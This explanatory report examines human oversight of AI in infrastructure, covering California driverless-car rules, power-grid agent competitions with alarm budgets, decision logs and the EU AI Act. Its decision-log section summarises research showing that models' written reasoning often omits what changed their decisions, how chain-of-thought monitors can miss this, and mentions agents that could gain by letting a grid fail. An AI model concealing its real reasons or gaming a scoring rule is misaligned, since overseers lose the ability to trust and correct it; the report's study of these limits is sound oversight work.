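In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads, while the CPUC handles passenger service. In April the DMV adopted a broad revision of its rules, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026). According to Automotive Fleet, under the new rules companies must report immobilised vehicles and the DMV can restrict the size of a fleet.

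Since 1 July 2026, a person must also answer the emergency line within 30 seconds, and within two minutes of an official request companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid an area, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Answering in 30 seconds is a great improvement on 53 minutes. But answering the call doesn't itself move a car, and directing cars to leave an area helps little if they are stuck.

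The CPUC has done less. In May its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and procedures. The staff accepted the description and approved an expansion of the service in August. Their approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* by Huneycutt (2026), mentions no test of the procedures. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December power cut, but the staff ruled that the safety of cars on the road was a matter for the DMV. *Track 1A Decision* by Baker (2026), a proposed decision issued in September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on emergency planning, which San Francisco had asked the CPUC to take up early.

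State legislators went further with Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September. From July 2028, companies must send a local technician when a stopped car obstructs traffic or when emergency officials ask for one, and must tell local governments where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. Officials will also be able to shut down or move a car remotely, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. That would let emergency crews override a car themselves, if the remote controls work when networks are down.

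A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. The December ambulance incident might only just have qualified for a fine, since the city's two calls about it were 27 minutes apart.

The law also addresses the queue of requests, though perhaps not fully. It requires companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If "capacity" means only data links and phone lines, a company could comply and still have too few people to answer. If it includes staff, the number required depends on whether the maximum is based on an ordinary day or on an evening when a third of the city has no power.

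## Grid control assistants that warn the operator: simulations and control-room studies

Waymo's cars requested human approval whenever their rules called for it, and during the power cut the requests overwhelmed the staff. RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, tried to prevent this kind of overload in a 2021 competition. AI agents operated a simulated grid, and each could raise only a limited number of alarms to warn that it was about to fail. Much of what researchers know about such assistants comes from simulations like this one. The AI tools in real control rooms mostly give advice, and people still decide what to switch.

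### Relieving an overloaded line

A transmission line heats up as it carries more power. Above its thermal limit, it can sag dangerously close to the ground, so automatic protection or an operator disconnects it, and its power moves to other lines. Suppose three identical lines each carry 100 MW and have a limit of 140 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 150 MW each. If one of those then disconnects, the last must carry 300 MW. To prevent such cascades, operators normally follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay secure after the failure of any single component.

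*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two main remedies for an overload. Operators can redispatch, which means paying some power plants to produce less and others to produce more. They can also change the grid's topology, or how its parts connect, at almost no cost, for example by switching a line on or off or by splitting a substation between its busbars, the metal bars that join lines, generators and customers.

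Suppose lines A and B, each with a limit of 120 MW, supply a substation that serves a town using 100 MW and a factory using 80 MW. The power divides according to the lines' physical properties, so A carries 130 MW and B carries 50 MW. An operator can connect line A and the town to one busbar, and line B and the factory to the other. Line A then carries 100 MW and line B carries 80 MW, both within their limits.

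According to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), engineers today look for such solutions by hand and test them in simulations. Each solution has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 4 minutes, the operator has 11 minutes to choose it.

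An AI agent can search much faster. Most of the agents in RTE's competitions use reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method as the experimental pump controllers. The agent receives the state of the grid every five minutes and usually does nothing while every line is comfortably below its limit. When a line gets too close, the agent typically picks promising actions, simulates them and takes the one that best relieves the lines. The same program can show its choice to a person and wait before acting.

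### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions in 2019, and they ran every year until 2023, as *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) recounts. The first used a 14-node grid, and later ones used grids with up to 118 substations. Most ran on Grid2Op, a free simulator from RTE in which an agent fails if any customers lose power. By default, the agent can change only one substation and one line at each five-minute step.

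Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second- and third-placed entries in 2022 used a simulator to search a list of possible actions, without any learning.

The competitions also leave out much of an operator's job, because Grid2Op itself controls voltage and balances generation with demand. An agent could therefore win every competition without dealing with the kind of runaway voltage rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

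### Alarms on a budget

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 competition, which attracted 100 participants. Agents operated a grid of 36 substations in 24 week-long scenarios. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. Running the grid cheaply and without blackouts counted for 70% of the final score, and alarms for 30%.

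Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention budget, which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. An agent that had used up the budget therefore had to wait 16 hours before it could warn again. This limit was a simple defence against the stream of false alerts that Copenhagen's dispatchers faced.

An alarm also had to name which of three areas was in trouble. It counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout. Marot and colleagues set the ideal at 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem. The score for a valid alarm was

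*100 × (1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) ÷ 25)²) × area factor*

where the area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. The formula in the paper lacks the square, but all the scores it reports for valid alarms fit the squared version.

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout, 35 minutes' warning, right area | 100 |
| Blackout, 35 minutes' warning, wrong area | 67 |
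| Blackout, 20 minutes' warning, wrong area | 43 |
| Blackout, no valid alarm | −200 |

An agent that avoided a blackout got full marks however many alarms it had raised, so the only penalty for false alarms was the budget they used up. An agent that had just raised a valid alarm might also gain by letting the grid fail, instead of risking a later blackout without a warning. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior and found no sign of it.

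### Late warnings and wrong areas

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4 of its 8.

Both agents raised an alarm before each of the other seven blackouts, but at the wrong time. Six alarms came 10 minutes before the blackout, which the rules treated as too late, and one came 75 minutes before. An experienced operator might still achieve something in 10 minutes, so the share of valid alarms may understate how useful the warnings were.

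The agents were worse at locating the trouble. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms had the right area, whereas random choice would have been right about three times. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence of skill. An operator who started in the wrong area would lose part of the 35 minutes.

The winner looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no series of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted sooner to overloads and used up its alarm budget faster. It had less than one unit left, too little to raise an alarm, 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

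Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other programs, one that never acted and one that searched for good actions. The first rule raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive program and 10 for the active one. Adding simulated line failures raised these figures to 21 and 13. Such rules can predict fairly well when an unattended grid will fail, but they are less reliable when a program sometimes prevents the failure, so better programs may need better alarms.

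No people took part as operators. The simulation represented the operator's attention as a number, and alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The competition measured how often agents could predict their own failures, but it did not test whether a person with 35 minutes' warning could have prevented them.

### Alerts about a possible line failure

The 2023 competition required a different kind of warning. Agents had to raise an alert if they might be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, one of the contestants. An operator could use the alert to strengthen the grid before a line failed.

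Grid2Op includes a reward for training agents to do this. After the opponent disconnects a line, the agent receives these points by default:

| | No blackout within an hour | Blackout within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent beforehand | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

If the chance of a blackout is p, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p, so alerting is better when p is above 1/7, about 14%. An agent trained this way should therefore alert the operator even when a blackout is quite unlikely, and just above that threshold about six alerts in seven would be false. By choosing these four point values, a designer decides how many false alerts an operator should put up with for each real one.

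The official score used a separate rule for alerts and gave them 25% of the weight, with 60% for operating the grid and 15% for using renewable energy. Artelys reports that its agent came first with 64.96 points, ahead of the next agent's 64.11. That agent scored higher on grid operation and renewable use, but Artelys led on alerts, 61 points to 49. Van der Sar and colleagues, however, list Artelys second in 2023.

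### A confident agent with the wrong objective

These agents warn the operator only when they predict that they will fail by their own standard, which in the competitions means a blackout. If that standard leaves out some kind of harm, an agent can cause it without raising an alarm.

The substation example shows how this could happen. Splitting the substation removed the overload, so the agent would have no reason to warn anyone. But the town now depends entirely on line A and would lose power at once if that line failed. Before the split, line B would have taken over the full 180 MW if line A had failed. That is 50% above line B's limit, but under the competition's rules it would have stayed connected for about 15 minutes, giving an operator time to act.

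An agent trained in the 2021 competition might well choose this split. The opponent attacked only the same ten lines, so if line A was not among them, training would have done little to teach the agent that relying on it was dangerous. A real operator following the N-1 standard would have to consider the failure of each line.

More training would not necessarily help, because an agent can get better at predicting whether it will meet its objective without learning anything about whether the objective is right. Designers can add missing goals, as the competitions did with renewable energy, but someone has to notice the omission first.

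The alarms could even make such errors harder to catch, because an operator who learns to rely on them will look less closely when there are none. Marot and colleagues hope that good warnings will free operators from constant supervision, which they say may be physiologically impossible. That aim is reasonable, given what Bainbridge wrote about the limits of attention.

### Checking proposals and comparing options

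One safeguard is to simulate an action before carrying it out. Most competition agents already do this, but they generally check the simulation only for overloads, so the split substation would pass. A check is more useful if it applies a standard that the agent does not already use.

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates an assistant that comes closer to this. It proposes several switching actions in under a second and tests how the grid would cope with a line failure after each one. The operator then chooses. This test should reveal the town's dependence on line A, but it would not reveal harm unrelated to power flows, such as switch wear from overuse.

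Simulators also differ from real grids. In a separate part of the 2023 competition, Artelys' agent scored 66.24 on the simulator it had trained with and 61.74 on a more realistic one. Retraining raised the second score to 63.29. The drop is modest, but neither test used a real grid. A check that uses the same simulator as the agent can also make the same mistakes.

Another safeguard is to let the operator choose among several options. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to plan for congestion. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It gives evidence for and against several options, instead of a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject. *GridOptions tool real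 world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* reports that the options differ in their behaviour and in how they balance security against complexity.

An operator who compares a split substation with an option that keeps both lines connected may notice the town's exposure even if the software does not measure it. This works only if at least one option on the screen avoids the problem. All of them could share it if the objective leaves it out.

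*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed simple strategies could reduce congestion by 10% to 20%, but that it covers only eight substations and is too slow for real-time use. The tool therefore plans a day ahead, which gives operators hours to question a proposal. A faster version would be useful in emergencies but would leave operators less time to question what it proposes.

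### What studies with people have measured

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, with RTE and TenneT among its participants. Its plans cover full human control, arrangements in which people and AI learn from each other, and full AI control. AI4REALNET (2026) presents a platform called AINETUS, which combines Grid2Op with learned agents, a screen for the operator and an alarm function.

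The project's official report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, along with procedures for assessing operators' workload and trust. It also describes programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. However, the report gives no results from operators, and a simulated attack tests whether an AI can keep meeting its objective under pressure, not whether the objective is right.

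Viebahn and co-authors (2025) evaluated the user experience of GridOptions, because developers need to know both whether such tools work and whether operators can use them. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* presents a way to measure trust, mental workload and usability, and applies it to an early tool that recommends how grid operators should respond to equipment failures.

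*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment, but in a simulated chemical plant. It examines whether people's behaviour can predict if they will respond correctly to alarms. Ninety-two volunteers took part in four groups of 23, and one group had an AI assistant. They were 25 years old on average and had training in chemical engineering, so it is unclear how well the findings would apply to experienced grid operators.

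Measures of usability and trust don't show whether an operator would catch a wrong objective. An operator might find a tool easy to use, trust it and accept its bad advice. Experiments that test how many grid operators notice a wrongly specified assistant are hard to find, though one need not be difficult to run. Researchers could train an agent in Grid2Op without penalising it for leaving towns dependent on one line, mix its proposals with sound ones, and record how often operators rejected the bad ones before the decision deadline. They would also need to count the good proposals operators rejected, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

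### RAND's simulations of a grid with more AI users

An assistant that behaves well in tests may still cause trouble when many companies use similar software. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. The grid's performance became less stable as more of the simulated operators used AI that gave them a wider choice of actions.

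These operators are not control-room staff. They are companies that generate electricity and companies that buy it on behalf of customers. At each step, the simulation picks one of them at random to change how much it generates or consumes, unless a communication failure has cut it off. The grid's overall performance is roughly

*benefit to consumers − cost of generation − penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand*

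A company usually picks the option with the highest payoff, but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of each option is proportional to e^(T × payoff), so a higher T makes poor choices rarer. Companies with AI choose from all possible options, while the others consider only small changes to what they are doing now.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with 1 to 12 AI users among the generators and the same number among the buyers. When few companies used AI, performance rose and stayed high. As more companies used AI, performance rose faster, but more runs then dropped to a much lower level.

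The cause was the size of the mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company makes a poor choice once in 200 turns. A company that can only make small changes might be wrong by 5 MW, which the next company can easily correct. A company that can make changes of any size might be wrong by 500 MW, and the next few may be unable to compensate or may make mistakes of their own.

Tapia and colleagues separately tested three other advantages of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option. None of them caused the drop. When they limited companies with AI to small changes, performance was stable but well below the best runs. An intermediate limit might do better, but they did not test one.

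The results are stronger evidence about the danger of large, sudden actions than about AI. Nothing in the simulation learns, and a company "with AI" is just one with more options. In the main runs, such a company was no better than the others at choosing among its options, though a real AI presumably would be. The model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model it was based on. Tapia and colleagues present the findings as a reason for more research.

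RAND's summary for general readers goes further than the working paper, reporting that operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by operators who had it. In the working paper, the companies without AI were a steadying influence because their own mistakes were small.

The working paper recommends both human oversight and limits on what AI may do. The simulations support the limits, but they included no human overseer, so they can't show whether one would help. Grid2Op sets such a limit by allowing changes at only one substation per step, which gives a person a chance to react before the next change.

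### How much authority the software has

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis that discusses TenneT's control room, says the first AI tools for control rooms only assist operators with context and recommendations. A bad strategy proposed by GridOptions has no effect unless an operator adopts it.

Other tools are at an earlier stage. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by the American national laboratory NLR, shows an assistant that sorts alarms from the SCADA system and suggests responses. In one example, many substations have stopped sending measurements, and the assistant proposes restarting a communications link and prompts the operator to answer yes or no. This keeps a human in the loop, but a busy operator can press "yes" without considering other options. GridOptions is meant to avoid this problem by showing alternatives.

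Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed GridMind, a system in which language models coordinate several specialised programs and suggest strategies. To guard against invented answers, GridMind takes all its numbers from tested engineering tools and verifies them. This should prevent many factual errors, but a correct calculation can still support a bad plan if the request left out something important.

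Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS will move to LF Energy, an organisation that hosts open-source energy software. A separate European initiative, AI.Grids, signed its first agreement in June 2026 and plans to release operational software in early 2027, according to Monti (2026). Grid companies that adopt such software will have to decide whether it may only advise operators or may also switch equipment by itself. If it can switch equipment, an operator who receives no alarm may learn of a bad decision only after the software has carried it out.

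## Decision logs: whether an AI's stated reasons reveal why it acted

An operator who learns of a bad switching decision only afterwards has to use the decision log to work out what happened. If a language model made the decision, the log may include its stated reasons in plain English, but experiments since 2025 have found that such reasons often leave out things that changed the model's decision.

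A log can hold three kinds of record. The operational record lists the system's inputs and actions. The stated reasons are text the model wrote, either a short explanation or a chain of thought, which is the steps many models write out before they answer. The approval record shows who accepted a proposal and when.

Engineers can easily assume that an AI's stated reasons reveal more about why it acted than they do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used written reasoning and found that 17 treated it as a way to interpret the model.

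### One entry in a pump log

Suppose the town with the 1,000-cubic-metre water tank replaces its old controller with a language model. The model proposes when to run the pumps, and an operator approves each proposal. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against using such models for safety decisions, but the utility thinks of pump scheduling as a way to save money. One afternoon the log gains this entry:

| Record | Entry |
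|---|---|
| Received | Tank 71% full, expected to fall to 38% by 21:00 with the pumps off. Peak electricity price from 17:00 to 21:00. Maintenance note: pump 2 overheated in March, since repaired |
| Objective | Lowest electricity cost, with the tank above 30% |
| Did | Proposed stopping both pumps at 16:58:00, stopped them at 16:58:13 |
| Stated reasons | The tank holds enough water for the evening, and stopping now avoids the peak price |
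| Approval | Operator 4, at 16:58:09 |
| Result | All limits met |

An engineer can see from the log entry what information the model had, what it did and how quickly the pumps responded, but not whether the tank was really 71% full. The log only copies the sensor's reading, and sensor readings can be wrong, as they were at Taum Sauk.

It is also unclear why the model stopped the pumps. The stated reasons fit the facts, but that doesn't show they were behind the decision. The official flood report at Wivenhoe Dam also fit the facts, though its author worked out the engineers' strategies weeks later. The maintenance note might have made the model less likely to run pump 2, even though the repair had made the note irrelevant. The engineer also can't tell whether the operator thought about the proposal for nine seconds or just clicked.

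The entry also contains nothing about what the objective left out. An engineer would notice the missing reserve for fighting fires only if they were already thinking about fires.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by introducing a known influence on its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

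In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention what influenced their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a complete one.

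Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the model itself may have changed. Scoring the same cases a different way gave an overall rate of 83%. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but on Young's main measure even the best model didn't acknowledge the hint in one case in ten.

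A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers, so a utility that stored only the final answers would lose much of the evidence. The utility may not have access to the full reasoning, however. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, note that customers using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models through its programming interface received only a summary of the reasoning.

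### Ordinary details that change a decision

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, so the problem could also arise in a pump log. The paper found less of this in models trained to reason at length.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave seven models, most of them now superseded, everyday choices such as which flight to book. They then added a passing remark, for example that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. Each model then switched between 31% and 53% of its choices. Another AI model, given the remark to look for, found signs of the remark's influence in the written reasoning for only 16% of the switched choices. When the seven models chose a software library for a coding task, the checking model found such signs in 93%.

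Telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing reduced the 16% to 5%, but they switched almost as often as before. A utility might well give its pump model a similar instruction to make it more objective, and the log would then contain more objective-sounding reasons for much the same decisions.

In a control room, a model would get most of its information from sensors and databases rather than from a user's messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects whether models disclose its influence. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the result of a software tool. When an answer followed the user's preference, all 15 models were more likely to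 state that they were tailoring it if the information had come in the message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap in only seven of them. The study used data such as emails and browsing histories rather than pump readings, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a control room, but a result that holds for all 15 models is unlikely to be a fluke.

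The short explanations in the pump log most resemble those in Tafveez (2026), *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, which tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since superseded. Each model had to decide whether to look at safety evidence before launching a product, and to justify its choice in three to five sentences. Tafveez then changed one detail and had the models decide again.

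Removing the cost of looking changed at least 91% of the selected decisions not to look, and almost every new explanation mentioned it. Presenting the evidence as a report to search for, instead of scattered background records, changed 48% to 80% of a set of borderline decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned this. Explanations could also stress a factor that had little effect. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. An investigator who relied on such explanations could therefore study the wrong variable. These figures don't show how often explanations mislead in general, because Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter.

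### The case for written reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that results like Anthropic's provide little evidence about the reasoning that matters most, such as planning sabotage. The planted hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, but it would probably need to work through a complex sabotage plan in writing.

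METR therefore used difficult maths problems and 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue hid the answer in an email exchange about a brainteaser. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In just three of those runs, the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR also had another model read the reasoning without seeing whether there had been a clue. That model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well on simple clues, which the tested models often failed to acknowledge. So a chain of thought can leave out the real reason and still reveal it, for instance when the model reaches an answer that its working doesn't support. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3, which are now superseded, and had to use a rather unnatural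 prompt to make them use the clues reliably.

There is other support for this view. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint is not the same as giving a false account, since no step-by-step explanation can include everything that happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because it makes that reasoning harder to disguise. AI companies already monitor written reasoning for misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier research at OpenAI found this monitoring highly reliable for catching models that cheated on coding tasks.

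But their own experiments show that a model can need written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out what influenced it. They gave models descriptions of patients with thyroid conditions and selected cases where the model almost never reached the right diagnosis without written reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note about the thyroid drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence.

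Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only after reasoning about everything else. They inserted the missing detail after the model had settled on an answer. This reproduced about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the note, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have, so the result may not apply to those.

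These findings are compatible with METR's. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to show up reliably in a model's written reasoning once the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, as it would with a difficult clue. Duzan and Cooper Stickland saw part of this effect. When they broke a remark into a chain of 6 to 15 facts that the model had to connect, detection rose from 12% to 51%, which still left about half of the switches unexplained. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence about elaborate plans, but weaker evidence about a small detail that tips a close decision, such as a note about pump 2.

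### A truthful record of a bad objective

Suppose the pump model's stated reasons are true, and it stopped the pumps only to avoid the peak price. At 21:00 the tank holds 380 cubic metres, and the warehouse fire from the original example breaks out. Even if the operator starts the pumps immediately, the tank loses 4 cubic metres a minute and runs dry after 95 minutes, 25 minutes too soon.

The tank needed to be at least 48% full to last until the fire was out. The log entry is correct that all limits were met, because the only limit was 30%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for deception would find none, and asking the model for a fuller explanation would produce more detail about electricity prices.

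A log is more useful here if it includes quantities that the objective ignores. One field could show how many minutes of fire-fighting water the tank holds. It would have read 177 when the model stopped the pumps and 95 four hours later, and the operator could have predicted this drop from the 38% forecast. Somebody has to think of the field first, but adding one takes little work, and a utility can add more after each near miss.

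### Too many entries, read too late

Keeping a log, which the EU's AI Act requires for some systems, is easier than reading it. A utility with 40 pumping stations that each make a decision every five minutes produces 11,520 log entries a day. Reading one day's entries would take 96 hours at 30 seconds each.

Software can pick out suspicious entries, but false alarms are a problem here too. If one entry in 1,000 conceals an influence worth finding, a detector as accurate as METR's would find nearly all of the utility's 12 or so real cases each day but also flag about 440 other entries, so only about one flag in 40 would be right. METR developed its detector for maths problems, and one for pump logs could be better or worse, but real cases would still be rare, as they were for the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen.

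Because routine reviews come too late for emergencies, they are best aimed at slow harm, such as pressure surges wearing out a pipe.

### Running the decision again

Engineers can replay a decision with one input changed instead of relying on the model's explanation. If the pump model stops the pumps with the maintenance note and keeps them running without it, the note probably mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. To allow this, the log must record every input and the model's exact version and settings. The new combination of inputs must also be physically possible, since a tank can't be both full and at low pressure.

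With fixed rules like those of the Maeslant barrier, one rerun is enough, because the same inputs always produce the same decision. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so engineers need many reruns. Bürger and colleagues use a formula from epidemiology:

*smallest share of decisions that depended on an input = (rate with it − rate without it) ÷ rate with it*

Suppose the model stops the pumps in 160 of 200 reruns with the note and in 100 of 200 without it. Then at least 60 of the 160 stops, or 37.5%, depend on the note. If the stated reasons mention the note in only 5 of those 160 stops, they are clearly incomplete.

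However, the formula can't show whether the actual stop at 16:58 was one of the 60. Replay reveals a pattern across many runs, but an accident investigator usually wants the cause of one decision. The pattern would still give the utility good reason to remove old maintenance notes from the model's inputs.

Engineers also have to suspect an input before they know to test it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). One AI model lists factors that might matter, and software creates pairs of cases that differ in only one of them. The software then looks for factors that change the tested model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, also now superseded, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. It cited religion in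 only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Finding such a small effect took 2,500 loan applications. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for all their experiments. A utility could reasonably run a large search before installing a new model, and rerun the model a few hundred times after an incident to test one suspicion.

Replay can also expose a bad objective if engineers change the situation instead of a detail. If they simulated a fire starting at 21:00 from the logged state, they would see the tank run dry without having to read the model's reasons. But as with the extra field in the log, someone has to think of testing for a fire.

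### What a recorded approval proves

The approval in the pump log proves that someone accepted the proposal, but not that they could have recognised a bad one. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by someone who lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They note that a high approval rate may mean that the model is very good or that the review is a formality.

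An invented example shows why the approval rate can't settle this. Two operators each review 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 1,000 | 970 |
| Bad proposals stopped | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Good proposals stopped | 0 | 15 |
| Share of overrides that were right | No overrides | 50% |
| Correct decisions overall | 98% | 98% |

Operator A makes as many correct decisions as Operator B, but the system would do the same things without A. If wrongly stopping a good proposal wastes some electricity and approving a bad one leaves the town without water for a fire, B is much more valuable. Judged by the approval log alone, B would look like the more difficult operator.

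Kasneci and Kasneci recommend measuring the quality of overrides, how long reviews take, how often operators refer a decision to someone else, and whether operators could have changed the outcome. To judge an override, the utility needs to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by running the rejected proposal in a simulator. The Swedish ambulance trial used patients' later vital signs for the same purpose.

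Review time is easier to measure. Nobody can work out a fire reserve in nine seconds unless it is already on the screen. But a long review doesn't prove much, because an operator can wait before clicking.

Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest planting errors on purpose and counting how many the reviewers catch. A utility could do this during normal work if a separate safeguard kept the planted proposals from reaching the pumps. This directly tests whether operators can catch mistakes, though they offer no data on how well it works. It also covers only the mistakes managers thought to plant. An operator could catch every one and still approve a schedule that left too little water to fight a fire, if nobody at the utility had considered that risk.

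## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of infrastructure

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require users of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to keep logs of what the systems do and to have trained people oversee them. It doesn't require utilities to test their operators with planted errors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 Act in July 2026.

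### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Flood defences are not on the list. Point 5 separately covers AI that sorts emergency calls or decides which ambulance goes first, whether or not it is a safety component, so the Act would cover a tool like Copenhagen's.

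The Act does not cover ordinary automation, because its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. This exclusion applies to the pumps at Taum Sauk, the voltage controllers in Spain and probably the Maeslant barrier's computer. Driverless cars use AI, but the Act mostly leaves them to the EU's vehicle legislation, which is due to adopt similar requirements.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adds another condition for high-risk status in draft guidelines. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the AI must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water utility but not at a neighbouring one.

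The meaning of "safety component" is less clear. *Recital 55*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but that it can function without. This description fits a fire alarm in a data centre but not an AI that runs a town's pumps, although the AI could do more damage than a faulty alarm. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the binding definition is wider.

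### An AI that only saves money

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's commentary, points out that the second condition also covers systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

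Under the amending regulation, Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and similar tasks, but Article 6(1b) brings such a system back in if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. An AI that only minimises costs or plans schedules will therefore often be excluded, but a provider can't exclude a system merely by calling it an optimiser.

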